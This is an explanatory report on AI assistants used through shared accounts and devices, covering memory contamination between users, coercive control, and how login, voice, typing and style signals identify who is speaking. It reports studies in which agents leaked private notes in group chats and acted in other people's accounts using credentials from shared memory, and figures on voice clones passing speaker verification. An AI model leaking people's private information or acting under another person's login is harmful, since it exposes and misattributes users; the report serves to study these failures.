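Ana has to read and sign the entry herself, which makes having an agent somewhat less convenient. Requiring her signature is reasonable for a lasting change to her limit on alcohol, which should come up rarely, but it makes little sense for every restaurant booking, because she may start approving frequent requests carelessly.

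## Several people behind one account or device

The travel agent and the carer both say they are acting for Ana, but most people who use an assistant under someone else's name don't say they are acting for anyone. For example, Ana's partner might use her logged-in tablet to ask what to drink with the lamb. The partner doesn't intend to change her profile, but the assistant may change it anyway because it treats everything entered in the account as coming from her.

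### Who shares, and why

Song and colleagues interviewed 36 people about shared AI accounts in Korea. Sixteen said their account had two users, six said it had six or more, and three couldn't give a number. The people in the survey were 34 years old on average, so sharing isn't limited to students. Song and colleagues also review earlier research on other kinds of account, which found four main reasons for sharing: families find it convenient, couples treat it as a sign of trust, colleagues need it to work together, and it saves money on subscriptions.

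*Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (Alzahrani and Sharma, 2026) found that people in Saudi Arabia also share ChatGPT accounts to save money, within families and even with strangers. The study drew on interviews with 31 young people, parents and teachers there and an analysis of nearly 2,000 social media posts. An account's history looks the same whether the people sharing it are a couple who may know each other's tastes well or strangers who know nothing about each other.

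Alzahrani and Sharma didn't measure how common sharing is either, so there is little basis for assuming that most accounts have several users or that each has only one.

Researchers have also done fairly little work on homes. In their 58 studies, Chen and colleagues found 118 cases where involving other people created a risk. Workplaces and other organisations accounted for 31 of these, shared accounts and conversations for 8, and households for 6. These counts probably depend more on which settings researchers studied than on where the problems occur.

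### How a partner's question becomes Ana's preference

If a background process finds Ana's limit from March and four recent questions about red wine in her account, it may infer that she has started drinking again, even though her partner asked the questions.

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) identifies two assumptions in current memory systems that produce this mistake. The systems use a user's ID to choose where to store a memory, but not to interpret it. And when two statements conflict, the systems overwrite the older one instead of keeping both and recording who said each. If Ana and her partner share a login, their memories go into the same store, and when their preferences conflict, only the most recent one is kept.

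The limit can also get in the partner's way. If the partner asks for a wine bar for their own birthday and the assistant declines, they may well type "ignore that, alcohol is fine", meaning only for themselves and only for that evening. The assistant receives an explicit instruction from "the user" that contradicts the profile, which is stronger evidence of a change than the four questions were.

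Sharing affects what people tell the assistant. Chen and colleagues describe users of shared accounts who left out sensitive details, edited their prompts, deleted their history or moved to a private account because others might see their conversations. Ana might never have mentioned her recovery if she had expected her partner to read it. A shared profile can therefore contain other people's preferences and lack the ones she cares about most. If she deletes the conversation where she set her limit, she may also lose the best evidence that she set it.

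### A test with two alternating users

*AFA*, which coined the term "persona confusion", tried to measure this kind of mixing with 15 pairs of invented users who had different profiles. The users in each pair alternated questions, as if they were two residents taking turns at one device. Each user asked ten questions, which gave 300 replies. In one setting, GPT-4o saw a single mixed history and no profiles. In the other two, it saw only the current user's history and profile.

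To score a reply, they converted it and both profiles into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how similar they were. A question about cooking will produce a reply that resembles a chef's profile whoever asks it, so they subtracted the similarity of a reference reply to the same question. Writing y for the reply, y* for the reference reply and p for a profile:

lift(y, p) = sim(y, p) − sim(y*, p)

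margin = lift(y, right person) − lift(y, wrong person)

A positive margin means that the reply leans towards the person who asked.

| Setting | Average margin | Replies leaning towards the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed history, no profile | −0.025 | 35.7% |
| Separate histories, fixed profiles | +0.018 | 60.3% |
| Separate histories, profiles updated after each turn | +0.020 | 61.3% |

The margin changed sign but moved by only 0.045, on a scale where similarity can range from −1 to 1. Even in the best setting, nearly four in ten replies matched the wrong person more closely, compared with the five in ten expected from guessing.

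Separate histories can't account for the whole improvement, because those two settings also gave the model a ready-made profile and the mixed setting didn't. When the system had to build each profile from conversation alone, only 41% of replies leaned the right way after 20 turns, much closer to the result in the mixed setting than in the other two.

The negative margin in the mixed setting is also weaker evidence of confusion than it looks. The margin compares each reply with a reference reply written to suit the person asking, so a bland reply that suits neither user will score below zero even if it contains nothing from the other user's conversations. Some mixing did occur. For example, a rock fan who asked about clothes got an answer that mentioned pastel hair colours, which came from the other user's earlier conversation about dyeing their hair for Easter. But the average margin doesn't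 show how often this happened.

Human readers did notice a difference. Two people rated how personal 50 replies seemed on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 2.3 in the mixed setting and 3.7 with separate, updated profiles. Neither measure tests whether an assistant respects a limit, since a reply to Ana could match her interests closely and still recommend a wine bar.

The experiment also assumed that the system always identified the speaker correctly. In this design, new information that contradicts a profile replaces the old entry. If the system attributed even one of the partner's sentences to Ana, separate memories would not protect her limit, because the sentence would go into her store.

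### Contamination without an attacker

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when several people share an agent and one user's reasonable instruction affects another user's results. They wrote 34 such instructions. In one, a user of a Slack workspace agrees with the agent that the "general" channel is only for official announcements. Later, a different user asks it to post a survey in the channel with the most members. The agent posts it in "random" instead of "general", the largest channel, so the survey reaches half as many people.

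The researchers used only later tasks that the agent completed correctly without the earlier instruction, then added the instruction and checked whether the result changed. As a fix, they had a language model rewrite each interaction without personal preferences or local conventions before saving it.

| Shared material | Results changed, no fix | Results changed, with rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Slack conversations | 57% | 6% |
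| Hospital records, eICU database | 71% | 33% |
| Hospital records, MIMIC-III database | 60% | 41% |

Rewriting worked well on conversation but less well on the hospital databases, because the agent also saved its program code and the rewriting didn't change that code. If one user asked for costs rounded to whole numbers, the rounding stayed in the code after the request was gone. Users would rarely have noticed, since 98% of the failures in the eICU tests without the fix were confident wrong answers. In the other 2%, the agent gave no answer.

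These rates come from instructions that the researchers designed to cause trouble, paired with related tasks and run on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they don't show how often colleagues or housemates affect each other in practice. The fix also doesn't work for a profile, because it removes personal preferences from shared memory, and a profile consists of those preferences. Ana's limit needs to stay in memory, recorded as hers.

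In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose shared memory held many people's passwords. Ordinary searches of the memory brought up someone else's login for 85% of the apps a task needed, but agents rarely used it. When the researchers replaced the user's own login with another person's and presented it as the user's record, seven models acted in the wrong account in 80–94% of runs. When the user's own login was also listed, one of those models did so in 1 of 35 runs and another in 0 of 35.

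So and colleagues then compared notes that differed only in whether they named the owner. Across 305 pairs of runs, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 cases to 1, though putting the name at the end of the line helped only some models. When the memory was accurate, each model completed three to five fewer tasks successfully with the notes that named owners.

Bu and colleagues found much the same with preferences as with passwords. Agents almost ignored a preference once the memory attributed it to someone else. "Ana asked never to see suggestions of drinks or bars" is therefore a safer note than "No drinks or bars", and "Ana's partner likes Barolo" is much safer than "Likes Barolo". But the name has to be right. When So and colleagues labelled another person's login as the user's own, much of the misuse returned. On a shared account, the software would make the same mistake with the partner's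 preference, writing "Ana likes Barolo" because Ana's is the only name it has.

### Following who said what in a group

In a group chat, the software can show the model who wrote each message, but it can't do this when people share a login. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 562 invented workplace chats among teams of 20. The assistant spoke for one employee and had private notes about that person, on subjects such as health or immigration status. GPT-5.5 revealed private information in 27% of group conversations and 14% of equivalent one-to-one conversations. Six of the seven models tested leaked more in groups.

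To find out why, they asked the models simpler questions about the same chats, beginning with who was taking part, and attributed each leak to the easiest question the model got wrong. The small Llama models had mostly lost track of the participants. This was rarely the problem for the strongest models, many of whose leaks came from misjudging what suited the whole group or weren't explained by any of the questions. Strong models thus seem able to keep track of who is who when the chat gives their names.

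Remembering it later is harder. Each question in the GroupMemBench tests comes from a particular member of an invented workplace group, and the right answer can depend on who asks. The best memory system answered 46% correctly. A plain keyword search of the original messages answered 43% correctly, more than four of the five memory systems. Low scores were expected because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that an ordinary search-based assistant had already failed, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

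Most errors came from failing to find the right message, which happened on 41–79% of questions, depending on the system. Models that had the message misread it on 7–24%. Yang and colleagues conclude that memory systems lose track of speakers when they condense conversations into notes. On questions about decisions that had changed, no system got more than about 27% right, and Mem0 got less than 5%.

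In *One Assistant, Many Memories*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from 50 Chinese group chats that included a working assistant. They scored models on both recalling information and using it. With the full history, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.51 out of 1 on requests that depended on one remembered statement, and 0.30 when remembered statements conflicted. EverMemOS, a memory system, recalled more than the same model did with the full history, but scored far lower on using what it recalled (0.25 against 0.43).

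In the conflicts in Hu and colleagues' test, the group had always settled on the newer statement. One group moved its departure from 1 May to 30 April, so a good reply uses 30 April. Ana's limit and her partner's taste for Barolo are a different kind of conflict, because both are still true. An assistant that learned only to prefer the latest statement would do better on the test but would serve Ana and her partner worse.

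### Four ways to keep people apart

Designers can avoid some of this by not mixing people's memories to begin with.

| Design | The partner's wine question | Ana's limit | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate profiles | Goes into the partner's profile | Applies when Ana uses her own profile | People switching profiles |
| Guest or temporary mode | Leaves nothing in memory | Usually doesn't apply | Someone turning it on |
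| Group chat without personal memory | Stays in that chat | Doesn't apply | The conversation starting as a group chat |
| Memory for each speaker | Goes into the partner's memory | Applies when the device recognises Ana | Correct recognition |

Products already offer versions of all four. OpenAI sells team plans in which each person has an account, though Song and colleagues think these only partly meet the needs of people who share. When it announced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024, OpenAI said a Temporary Chat would neither use memory nor add to it. Anthropic added a similar incognito mode to Claude in 2025. In 2021, Google introduced a guest mode for its Assistant speakers that stops personal results and doesn't save requests to the owner's account. When OpenAI launched group chats in November 2025, it said ChatGPT would not use personal memory in them or create new memories from them.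 Since 2017, Google has let up to six people link their own accounts to one speaker, which tells them apart by voice.

Separate profiles protect Ana best if people use them, but they require the most effort from the household. Few people want to switch profiles to ask one question about lamb. Recognising each speaker removes that effort, but the system can misidentify who is speaking.

Guest modes and group chats keep what other people say out of the profile, but they also switch it off. If the partner leaves the kitchen speaker in guest mode and Ana asks for a dinner idea, it may suggest a wine sauce. If her friends plan a night out in a group chat, the assistant may propose a cocktail bar, even though she set the limit for just this kind of occasion. But if the limit stayed active, a guest who asked for a wine pairing and heard that this assistant doesn't suggest alcohol would learn something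 about Ana. Models leaked often enough in MuPPET's group chats that leaving personal memory out is a sensible default. Ana could still apply a limit to a particular group, perhaps worded so that it gives no reason.

Ordinary software can enforce whichever design a company chooses, once it can identify each user. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Microsoft team, describes a shared memory in which only the user who created an entry can change or delete it, even if everyone can read it. The partner, logged in as themself, couldn't change Ana's limit whatever they typed. A language model classifies entries as private or not, and it was right 96% of the time in tests with 93 invented users. A mistake could let the partner read a note about Ana's recovery.

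*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes the MemLeak experiments, in which any one of three measures stopped one user's entries from reaching another: splitting the store by user, filtering entries by owner, or checking ownership just before passing entries to the model. All three need the right user ID. If the partner is using Ana's login, AIM would record the partner as Ana and let them edit everything she wrote.

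### When the account holder has power over the user

The simplest rule for a shared account is to obey the account holder, and there are good reasons for it. The account holder is the one person a company can identify, bill and hold responsible, and someone has to be able to recover a stolen account or close it. An exception for other users would require the company to judge a private relationship from a few lines of text. A controlling partner could also pose as the victim and get the real account holder locked out of their own settings. In most homes, the account holder doesn't want to control anyone, and the rule does no harm.

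But some people do want control. Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour in which one person dominates another's daily life, for instance by watching their messages, restricting their money or cutting them off from friends. A shared account makes this easier. Song and colleagues recount earlier research in which a survivor of partner abuse said an ex-husband had logged into the survivor's Google account to track their location. Chats with an assistant can reveal more than a location, since people ask about their health, debts and relationships. Chen and colleagues report that private prompts about disagreements between people sharing an account were later used in confrontations.

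Suppose the account is in the partner's name, and Ana used it to set a limit on alcohol for herself. Under the simple rule, the partner can lift her limit, even though paying for the subscription doesn't give them the right to do so.

The problem is harder when the partner wrote the profile. The partner might have told the assistant never to discuss renting a flat or opening a bank account, knowing that Ana would use it. The records would correctly show that the instruction came from the account holder, who also set the profile, so an assistant that only checks who made a change will enforce the instruction against her.

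People also set up profiles for others out of kindness. A son might set up a tablet for his father, who has kidney disease, and ask for low-potassium recipes. If the father later types that he is tired of those recipes and wants potatoes, he contradicts the person who set the profile. Most people would say the father should decide what he eats, unless he had asked his son to hold him to the diet or could no longer make such decisions himself. The assistant usually can't tell whether either exception applies, and the instruction alone doesn't show whether a kind son or a controlling partner wrote it.

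A narrower rule would let the account holder close the account, cap spending and turn features on or off, but not decide for the other people who use it. Each adult would control the entries about themselves, and the assistant would not hide that someone else had written an instruction affecting them. The father would see that the potassium limit came from his son, and Ana would learn why the assistant wouldn't talk about flats.

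This rule also has risks. Ana could be in danger if a notice appears while her partner is watching, or if a record shows that she removed the partner's instruction. The rule works only if each adult has a separate login, because anyone who knows the password to a shared login can act as the account holder, whatever the company's policy says. A controlling partner may insist on knowing every password. Some survivors in the research that Song and colleagues describe dealt with this by opening secret email and social media accounts. For someone in that position, a private account may protect a profile better than any setting in the shared one.

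## Recognising the person by login, voice and habits

A private account protects Ana's profile only while she is the one using it. If she leaves her tablet unlocked, anyone in the house can type "Alcohol is fine again" under her name. To catch this, the assistant needs evidence of who is making the change. Logins, devices, voices and habits all provide some evidence, but none of them proves who it is.

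### What a login shows an hour later

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written mainly for US federal agencies, set three levels of assurance for logins. The chapter *Authentication Assurance Levels* defines each level as a degree of confidence that a person controls the account's *authenticator*, such as a password or a phone.

| Level | Confidence | What the person must show | Log in again after | Or after inactivity of |
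|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | One factor, such as a password | 30 days | No limit required |
| 2 | High | Two factors, such as a password and a code from a phone | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| 3 | Very high | A key that nobody can copy off its device, plus a PIN, password or biometric | 12 hours | 15 minutes |

A consumer assistant doesn't have to meet these levels. If Ana last logged in on her tablet two months ago, that login is older than the recommended limit for even the lowest level.

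All three levels describe the moment of login. After that, according to NIST's *Session Management*, the service gives the browser or app a secret, which the software presents again with later requests. The secret shows that each message came from the software where Ana logged in, but not who typed it. NIST states that browser cookies, which usually keep a session going, are not authenticators. It also forbids services from treating an access token by itself as a sign that the user is present.

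Suppose Ana logs in at noon on Saturday with two factors and puts the tablet down at 12:20. Her 14-year-old picks it up 50 minutes later, at 13:10. If the service has a one-hour inactivity limit, the session is still open. The child's typing then restarts the inactivity clock, and the session can continue until noon on Sunday. With a 15-minute limit, the session would have closed at 12:35.

Shorter limits would help, but NIST warns that constantly asking for credentials encourages people to find workarounds. In a family, the easiest workaround is to share the PIN.

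### Devices, secrets and fingerprints

Recognising a **known device** shows that the message came from Ana's tablet, as long as she hasn't lost it or given it away. If the tablet holds its own secret key, NIST lets that key count as something the user has. This is good evidence against a thief in another country who has stolen Ana's password, but almost none against someone who lives with her.

Entering a **password** shows only that the person knows it, so anyone who has watched Ana type hers can use it later. A **PIN** that unlocks a key on the device is hard to guess but has the same weakness. NIST requires at least four characters, recommends six, and requires that the key be disabled after no more than ten wrong attempts. Within that limit, a stranger guessing a random four-digit PIN would get in at most 0.1% of the time (10 in 10,000), but a child who has seen Ana enter it could get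 in on the first attempt.

A **passkey** is a secret key that a device uses in place of a password. The service sends a new random number, the device signs it, and the service checks the signature. The signature is tied to the real site's name and to that one number, so a fake login page can't pass it on and nobody can reuse it. The device normally asks for a fingerprint, a face or a PIN before it signs. NIST requires this step to be separate from unlocking the device, so if Ana unlocked the tablet at noon, that would not approve a request at ten past one.

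Requiring the user to unlock a key provides about the best evidence available for a typed preference change, since it shows that someone able to unlock the key was present and acted deliberately. But NIST allows the same PIN to unlock both the tablet and the key, so a child who knows that PIN can unlock both. Many passkeys also sync through a cloud account, so one that Ana created on her phone may work on the family tablet too. NIST bars synced keys from its highest authentication assurance level.

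**Face and fingerprint unlock** check a physical trait of the person approving the change. NIST requires these systems to match the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 comparisons, for every demographic group, and recommends that they reject the right person less than 5% of the time. The 1-in-10,000 limit assumes that the wrong person isn't trying to deceive the sensor. Because anyone can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from a glass, NIST accepts face and fingerprint checks only together with a physical device.

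A camera can also recognise Ana when she isn't approving anything, for example if she leans over to look at a recipe just as her child submits a change. NIST therefore requires a separate action, such as pressing a button, when a face scan alone would not show intent. A more ordinary failure occurs if Ana once added her child's fingerprint to the tablet so the child could play games. The sensor will correctly accept that finger, and the assistant may receive only confirmation that the unlock succeeded.

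### How well software knows a voice

The kitchen speaker has no fingerprint reader, so it has to identify people by voice. Voice recognition software turns a stretch of speech into a list of numbers that describes the voice, then compares it with a list stored when the user enrolled. If the similarity reaches a set threshold, the software accepts the voice as that user's. Researchers usually report the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

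*Beyond EER* (2026) gives this rate for four current systems on genuine speech. It was between 2.6% and 6.5% on most tests, but on one with audio sampled at 8 kHz, roughly telephone quality, it ranged from 6% for the best system to almost 30% for the worst. The microphone and the connection can therefore matter more than the choice of software.

In a home, the system must also tell several known people apart. *HyVox* (2026) reports that its voice system for low-power devices named the right member 96.6% of the time in test households of eight. At that rate, if a household makes 40 requests a day, the system will attribute one or two of them to the wrong person. Guests are harder to handle because each enrolled voice is another that a guest might resemble. A threshold tuned for two members let in 32.1% of guests once there were 20, so the threshold has to change as people enrol.

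Telling family members apart by voice is probably harder than these averages suggest. *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* (2021) points out that people who live together tend to share accents and surroundings, so its test households were made deliberately difficult. Ana's sister may sound very much like her, which makes an average false acceptance rate a poor guide to how often a system would mistake her for Ana.

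Someone can also imitate Ana's voice with software. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three free voice-cloning programs on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They then played the clones to a voice recognition system set to accept the wrong person only 0.01% of the time. It accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the clones, depending on the program. Hong and colleagues built the recognition system from a published design, so Google's or Amazon's might do better or worse. A person who has dinner with Ana every night could easily record 20 minutes of her speech.

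A second program can check the voice for signs of cloning. Hong and colleagues trained a detector that had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from programs covered in its training data, and 24.84% on speech from eight other programs. Background noise raised the 0.83% rate to 16.24%, but adding noise to the training data brought it down to 2.55%. The noise problem therefore looks fixable, but new cloning programs are a harder problem because they keep appearing.

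Having a person listen to the voice isn't a dependable backup. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played pairs of clips to 304 listeners. When one clip was a real person and the other a clone of that person's voice, listeners judged them to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. They rarely made this mistake with two different people whose voices were similar. Another 300 listeners, asked whether a clip was real or generated, recognised clones only 61% of the time.

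In most households, nobody would clone a voice to change a restaurant preference, but they may not need to. AARP, the US organisation for older people, quotes Google's warning that a similar voice or a recording might pass voice recognition. Services that follow NIST's guidelines must not use voice comparison for authentication.

### What Google and Amazon let a voice do

Google and Amazon use voice matching mainly to decide what a smart speaker plays, reveals or buys. The table draws on Google's *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match* and *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, and Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* and *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*.

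| Feature | Recognised voice | Unrecognised voice |
|---|---|---|
| Google: personal results, such as a calendar | Gets their own | Counts as a guest and gets none |
| Google: music and YouTube | Uses their own accounts, if linked | Uses those of the first person who set up voice matching |
| Amazon: shopping, default setting | Can buy | Can buy |
| Amazon: shopping, "Only recognized voices" | Can buy, if selected | Can't buy, although the setting doesn't cover digital goods such as Kindle books |
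| Amazon: notes that someone asked Alexa to remember | Can get them | May be able to get them |

Google's protection works only if someone in the house has turned it on. Otherwise, anyone can ask for personal results if the person who set up the speaker allowed them. On Amazon's devices, a recognised person also gets their own messages, calendar and reminders, according to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?*. Amazon also offers a confirmation code for purchases, but the buyer has to say it out loud, so the rest of the family will soon know it.

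Alexa's notes are the feature closest to a profile, and Amazon warns that anyone using the devices may be able to access them. If Ana asked Alexa to remember that she is in recovery, a visitor might hear about it. Whether her limit holds also depends on who can change what the speaker remembers. A voice match could control that too, but the software would have to run it before saving a preference as well as before reading one out.

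The smart speaker may also pick up remarks not meant for it. Joining Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, turns on a mode that accepts follow-up requests without the wake word. Amazon admits that Alexa may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a follow-up. If Ana asks for a dinner idea and her partner then says to her, "I could go for a red tonight", the smart speaker might treat both sentences as one conversation. Matching the voice separately for each sentence would help, even with a modest error rate.

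### Typing rhythm, writing style and shared memories

Software can measure a person's typing rhythm from how long they hold each key and how long they pause between keys. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of recognising typists, using recordings of 85 people who typed the same 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks. Within the same week, the equal error rate was 14.6% for the best method and 27.2% for the worst. Seven weeks later, the rates had risen to 25.5% and 37.1%.

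These conditions were favourable in some ways, because everyone typed fixed passwords and Parkinson and colleagues excluded attempts in which someone moved the cursor back to correct a mistake. A message typed on a tablet with autocorrect would probably be harder to attribute. An assistant could update its record of Ana's typing rhythm from recent messages, but on a shared tablet the child would have written some of those, and the record would gradually describe both of them.

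Writing style should stay the same when a person changes keyboards. Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) tested in *PromptPrint* whether writing style identifies people from their chatbot prompts, using 20 prompts from each of 1,034 users. Half the prompts were shorter than about 98 characters. The best method for checking whether a prompt came from an enrolled user had an equal error rate of 38.1%, where guessing would give 50%. At a threshold that accepted only 1% of outsiders, it recognised 16.6% of genuine prompts.

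The test was stricter than a household would need, because it scored each outsider by their closest match among more than 800 enrolled users. Ana's assistant would compare a message with only one person or a few. But the data identified users by internet address, which families often share, so some of the "users" may have been households like Ana's. Patel and colleagues argue that this mixing made the task harder and that clean data would give better results, which seems right. The best method relied on word choice, which reflects what people ask about as well as how they write, and people who live together often ask about the same things.

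Forensic linguists do better because they have more text. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) tested six methods on emails, text messages and tweets. For each Twitter user, they compared 2,000 words and punctuation marks of known writing with 500 of uncertain origin. They also had GPT-4o imitate each writer, and the methods rejected most of the imitations, partly because the model's vocabulary was more varied than a real person's. Zeng and Nini also recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife in 2012 and emailed her family in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but linguists found that he used them in different grammatical positions.

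That analysis had years of emails to work with, but "Alcohol is fine again" is only four words long, too short to show habits such as a fondness for semicolons. Style may help an assistant detect, over several weeks, that two people are using one account, but it can't show who wrote a single short update. It may also count against Ana if she uses a writing tool. When Patel and colleagues had a model paraphrase the prompts, the share they matched to the right user fell from 64% to 43%.

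The assistant could instead ask about something only Ana should know. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a login in which a language model asks questions based on a user's personal information or recent activity. The model judges answers by their meaning, so the user doesn't have to remember exact words. This could stop a stranger who has stolen a password. It is much weaker at home, because Ana's partner knows a lot about her and anyone holding the tablet can scroll up and read earlier conversations. A question such as "What did you tell me in March about your health?" could also reveal that Ana had discussed her health with the assistant.

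### Adding up the evidence

These signals are easier to compare with a single measure. The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is the chance of seeing it if Ana is there, divided by the chance of seeing it if someone else is. It updates the odds that the person is Ana:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a voice match accepts Ana 95% of the time and other people 2% of the time. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5. If Ana and others use a tablet equally often, the odds that Ana is speaking are 1 to 1 before the match and 47.5 to 1 after it, so the probability rises from 50% to about 98% (47.5 / 48.5). Now suppose Ana is three times as likely as the others to write "pls" in a message. That cue has a ratio of 3 and, on its own, raises the probability from 50% to only 75%.

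The same calculation works for the measured error rates:

| Signal, when it points to Ana | Chance if it is Ana | Chance if it is someone else | Ratio | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice match (invented) | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 98% |
| Typing rhythm, best method, same week | 85.4% | 14.6% | 5.8 | 85% |
| Typing rhythm, best method, seven weeks later | 74.5% | 25.5% | 2.9 | 75% |
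| Prompt style, equal-error threshold | 61.9% | 38.1% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Prompt style, strict threshold | 16.6% | 1% | 16.6 | 94% |

More than 83% of Ana's own messages would fail the strict test in the last row. A failure has a ratio of 0.834 / 0.99, or about 0.84, which lowers the probability only from 50% to 46%. So the assistant usually learns almost nothing from this test. A failed voice match is far more informative, because its ratio of 0.05 / 0.98 lowers the probability from 50% to about 5%.

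The starting odds matter as much as the signal. If the tablet lives in the child's room and Ana uses it one time in ten, the same voice match raises the probability that she is speaking to only 84%. The 2% figure is an average over other people. If Ana's sister passes as her 20% of the time, a match leaves a 17% chance that the sister is speaking, starting from even odds. If 5% of other people's attempts use the most successful voice-cloning program that Hong and colleagues tested, the ratio falls from 47.5 to about 16.

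When there are two signals, it is tempting to multiply their ratios. Voice and the "pls" cue would give 47.5 × 3 = 142.5, or a probability of 99.3%. This is correct only if the signals are independent for Ana and also for everyone else. In general:

ratio of A and B together = ratio of A × ratio of B once A is known

A recording of Ana can reproduce both her voice and her favourite phrases, so recognising the phrases adds hardly any evidence to recognising the voice. An open session and a known device are even more closely linked, since anyone who picks up Ana's logged-in tablet has both. If the assistant counted them as separate evidence, it would be more confident than it should be.

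Signals from different sensors are more likely to fail at different times. *CL-UZH submission to the NIST SRE 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2025) reports that a Zurich team's combined voice and face system did consistently better than either part alone in a 2024 speaker recognition test run by NIST. Combining voice and face can still mislead a kitchen display, which may detect Ana's face while her sister, standing beside her, is speaking.

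Designers can use a probability to see which signals deserve any weight, though it doesn't settle what to do. They can replace the invented figures with ones they have measured in real homes.

### When Ana doesn't sound like herself

Platforms treat a sudden change of tone or values as a possible sign that a different person is typing. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes StyloCPA, a method that searches a user's whole history for abrupt shifts in style, which can mean that the owner has sold the account or handed it to a bot. After a sale, the new owner writes everything, so the shift is large and lasting. A shift is harder to detect when a child borrows a tablet, because the child may leave only one line between two of Ana's own messages.

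A message that lifts Ana's limit contradicts her profile whoever sends it. The chance of a contradiction is 100% whether Ana has changed her mind or her child wrote the message, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the contradiction does not help to identify the sender. Judging who sent it then depends on how often Ana lifts her own limits compared with how often other people try to.

Tone is only slightly more informative than content. Patel and colleagues found that a person's style varies with the topic, the length of the prompt and how hard they are thinking. Ana may write curtly because she is on a train, or warmly because her sister has just got engaged. If she has been drinking, her spelling and her wishes may both differ from what they were in March, even though she is still the author.

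Treating such shifts as signs of an impostor would lead an assistant to reject real users. Grief, illness, a new faith or the end of a marriage can change what people want and how they write in the same week. An assistant that doubted Ana's identity whenever she changed would obstruct her most when her old profile no longer fitted. An unexpected message can be a reason to look for other evidence, such as which device sent it, but its being unexpected is poor evidence of who wrote it.

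### The privacy cost of checking

An assistant could keep checking who is using it after login by comparing voices, faces and typing throughout a conversation. NIST permits this kind of monitoring but requires a risk assessment, noting that most of the characteristics a service might monitor have privacy implications. There are good reasons to object to it in a home, where a smart speaker would have to analyse the voices of guests and children who never agreed to it in order to tell them from the user's. A controlling partner could also misuse a log of who spoke and when.

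Analysing writing style raises a different worry, because it needs no sensor and people may not know about it. Patel and colleagues warn that ordinary prompts could become a means of surveillance. Their system picked the right author from more than 800 users 64% of the time, but it was bad at deciding whether to accept a single prompt. The technique is therefore better suited to tracking Ana than to protecting her profile. A company that wanted to link her anonymous account to her named one could collect dozens of messages and tolerate some mistakes, but an assistant protecting her profile has to judge one message and get it right.

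Making recognition optional answers part of the objection. Google and Amazon do this by asking people to enrol. Amazon describes voice and face recognition on its Echo Show displays as something a user sets up for a more personal experience. Enrolment gives Ana a choice, but it gives none to a visitor whose voice the speaker compares with hers.

The other choice is to compare the sample on the device. NIST recommends this because a central store of biometric data allows attacks on a larger scale. It also requires systems to erase the sample after use. Google stores the voice model only on the user's devices, but the device sends it to Google's servers for each comparison, and Google then deletes that copy. Amazon keeps its voice models in the cloud, updates them over time, and deletes one if it has not recognised the voice for 18 months. Systems built for low-power hardware, such as *HyVox*,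 suggest that smart speakers could do more of the comparison on the device.

Constant monitoring is hard to justify for a profile because people rarely change its important entries. A single fingerprint check when Ana lifts her limit would give better evidence than hours of listening. With a passkey, the fingerprint never leaves her phone, and the assistant's company receives only a signature. NIST requires services to offer an alternative to biometrics, so Ana could use a PIN, provided it isn't the one her family uses to unlock the tablet.

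## Children using a parent's account

Ana's 14-year-old knows the PIN to her tablet and sometimes borrows it for homework. The assistant may mistake the child's words for Ana's, as it may when adults share a login. It will also treat the child as an adult, because the child gets Ana's permissions along with her preferences.

ChatGPT applies extra safeguards to accounts that OpenAI believes belong to teenagers, covering subjects such as graphic violence, sexual roleplay and unhealthy dieting. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also describes tests of how its models handle age-restricted goods, presumably including alcohol, with users under 18. Ana has an adult account, so it doesn't have the teen safeguards, and it may be connected to her mailbox.

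Some of a parent's preferences may be unsuitable for a child. Suppose Ana is a nurse and has told the assistant to give drug doses without warnings. That is reasonable for her, but her child will also get answers without warnings. Ana has also told the assistant not to suggest alcoholic drinks, and this protects anyone using the tablet. If the child types "Alcohol is fine again", perhaps only to get help with a school play set in a pub, both of them lose that protection. On a teenager's own account, the company's safeguards would stay in place whatever the teenager typed.

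A child can also overwrite a parent's profile without loosening any restrictions. If Ana's child spends a few evenings asking for simpler explanations, Ana's profile may record that she likes short words and has a history exam in May.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the age of the account, the times of day when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about. The prediction can override the date of birth given at sign-up. It can also change later, so an account may lose its adult status after months of ordinary use.

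If the system estimates that the user is under 18, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. The account stays active, and its owner gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age. OpenAI also applies the safer version when it has incomplete information or isn't confident about someone's age.

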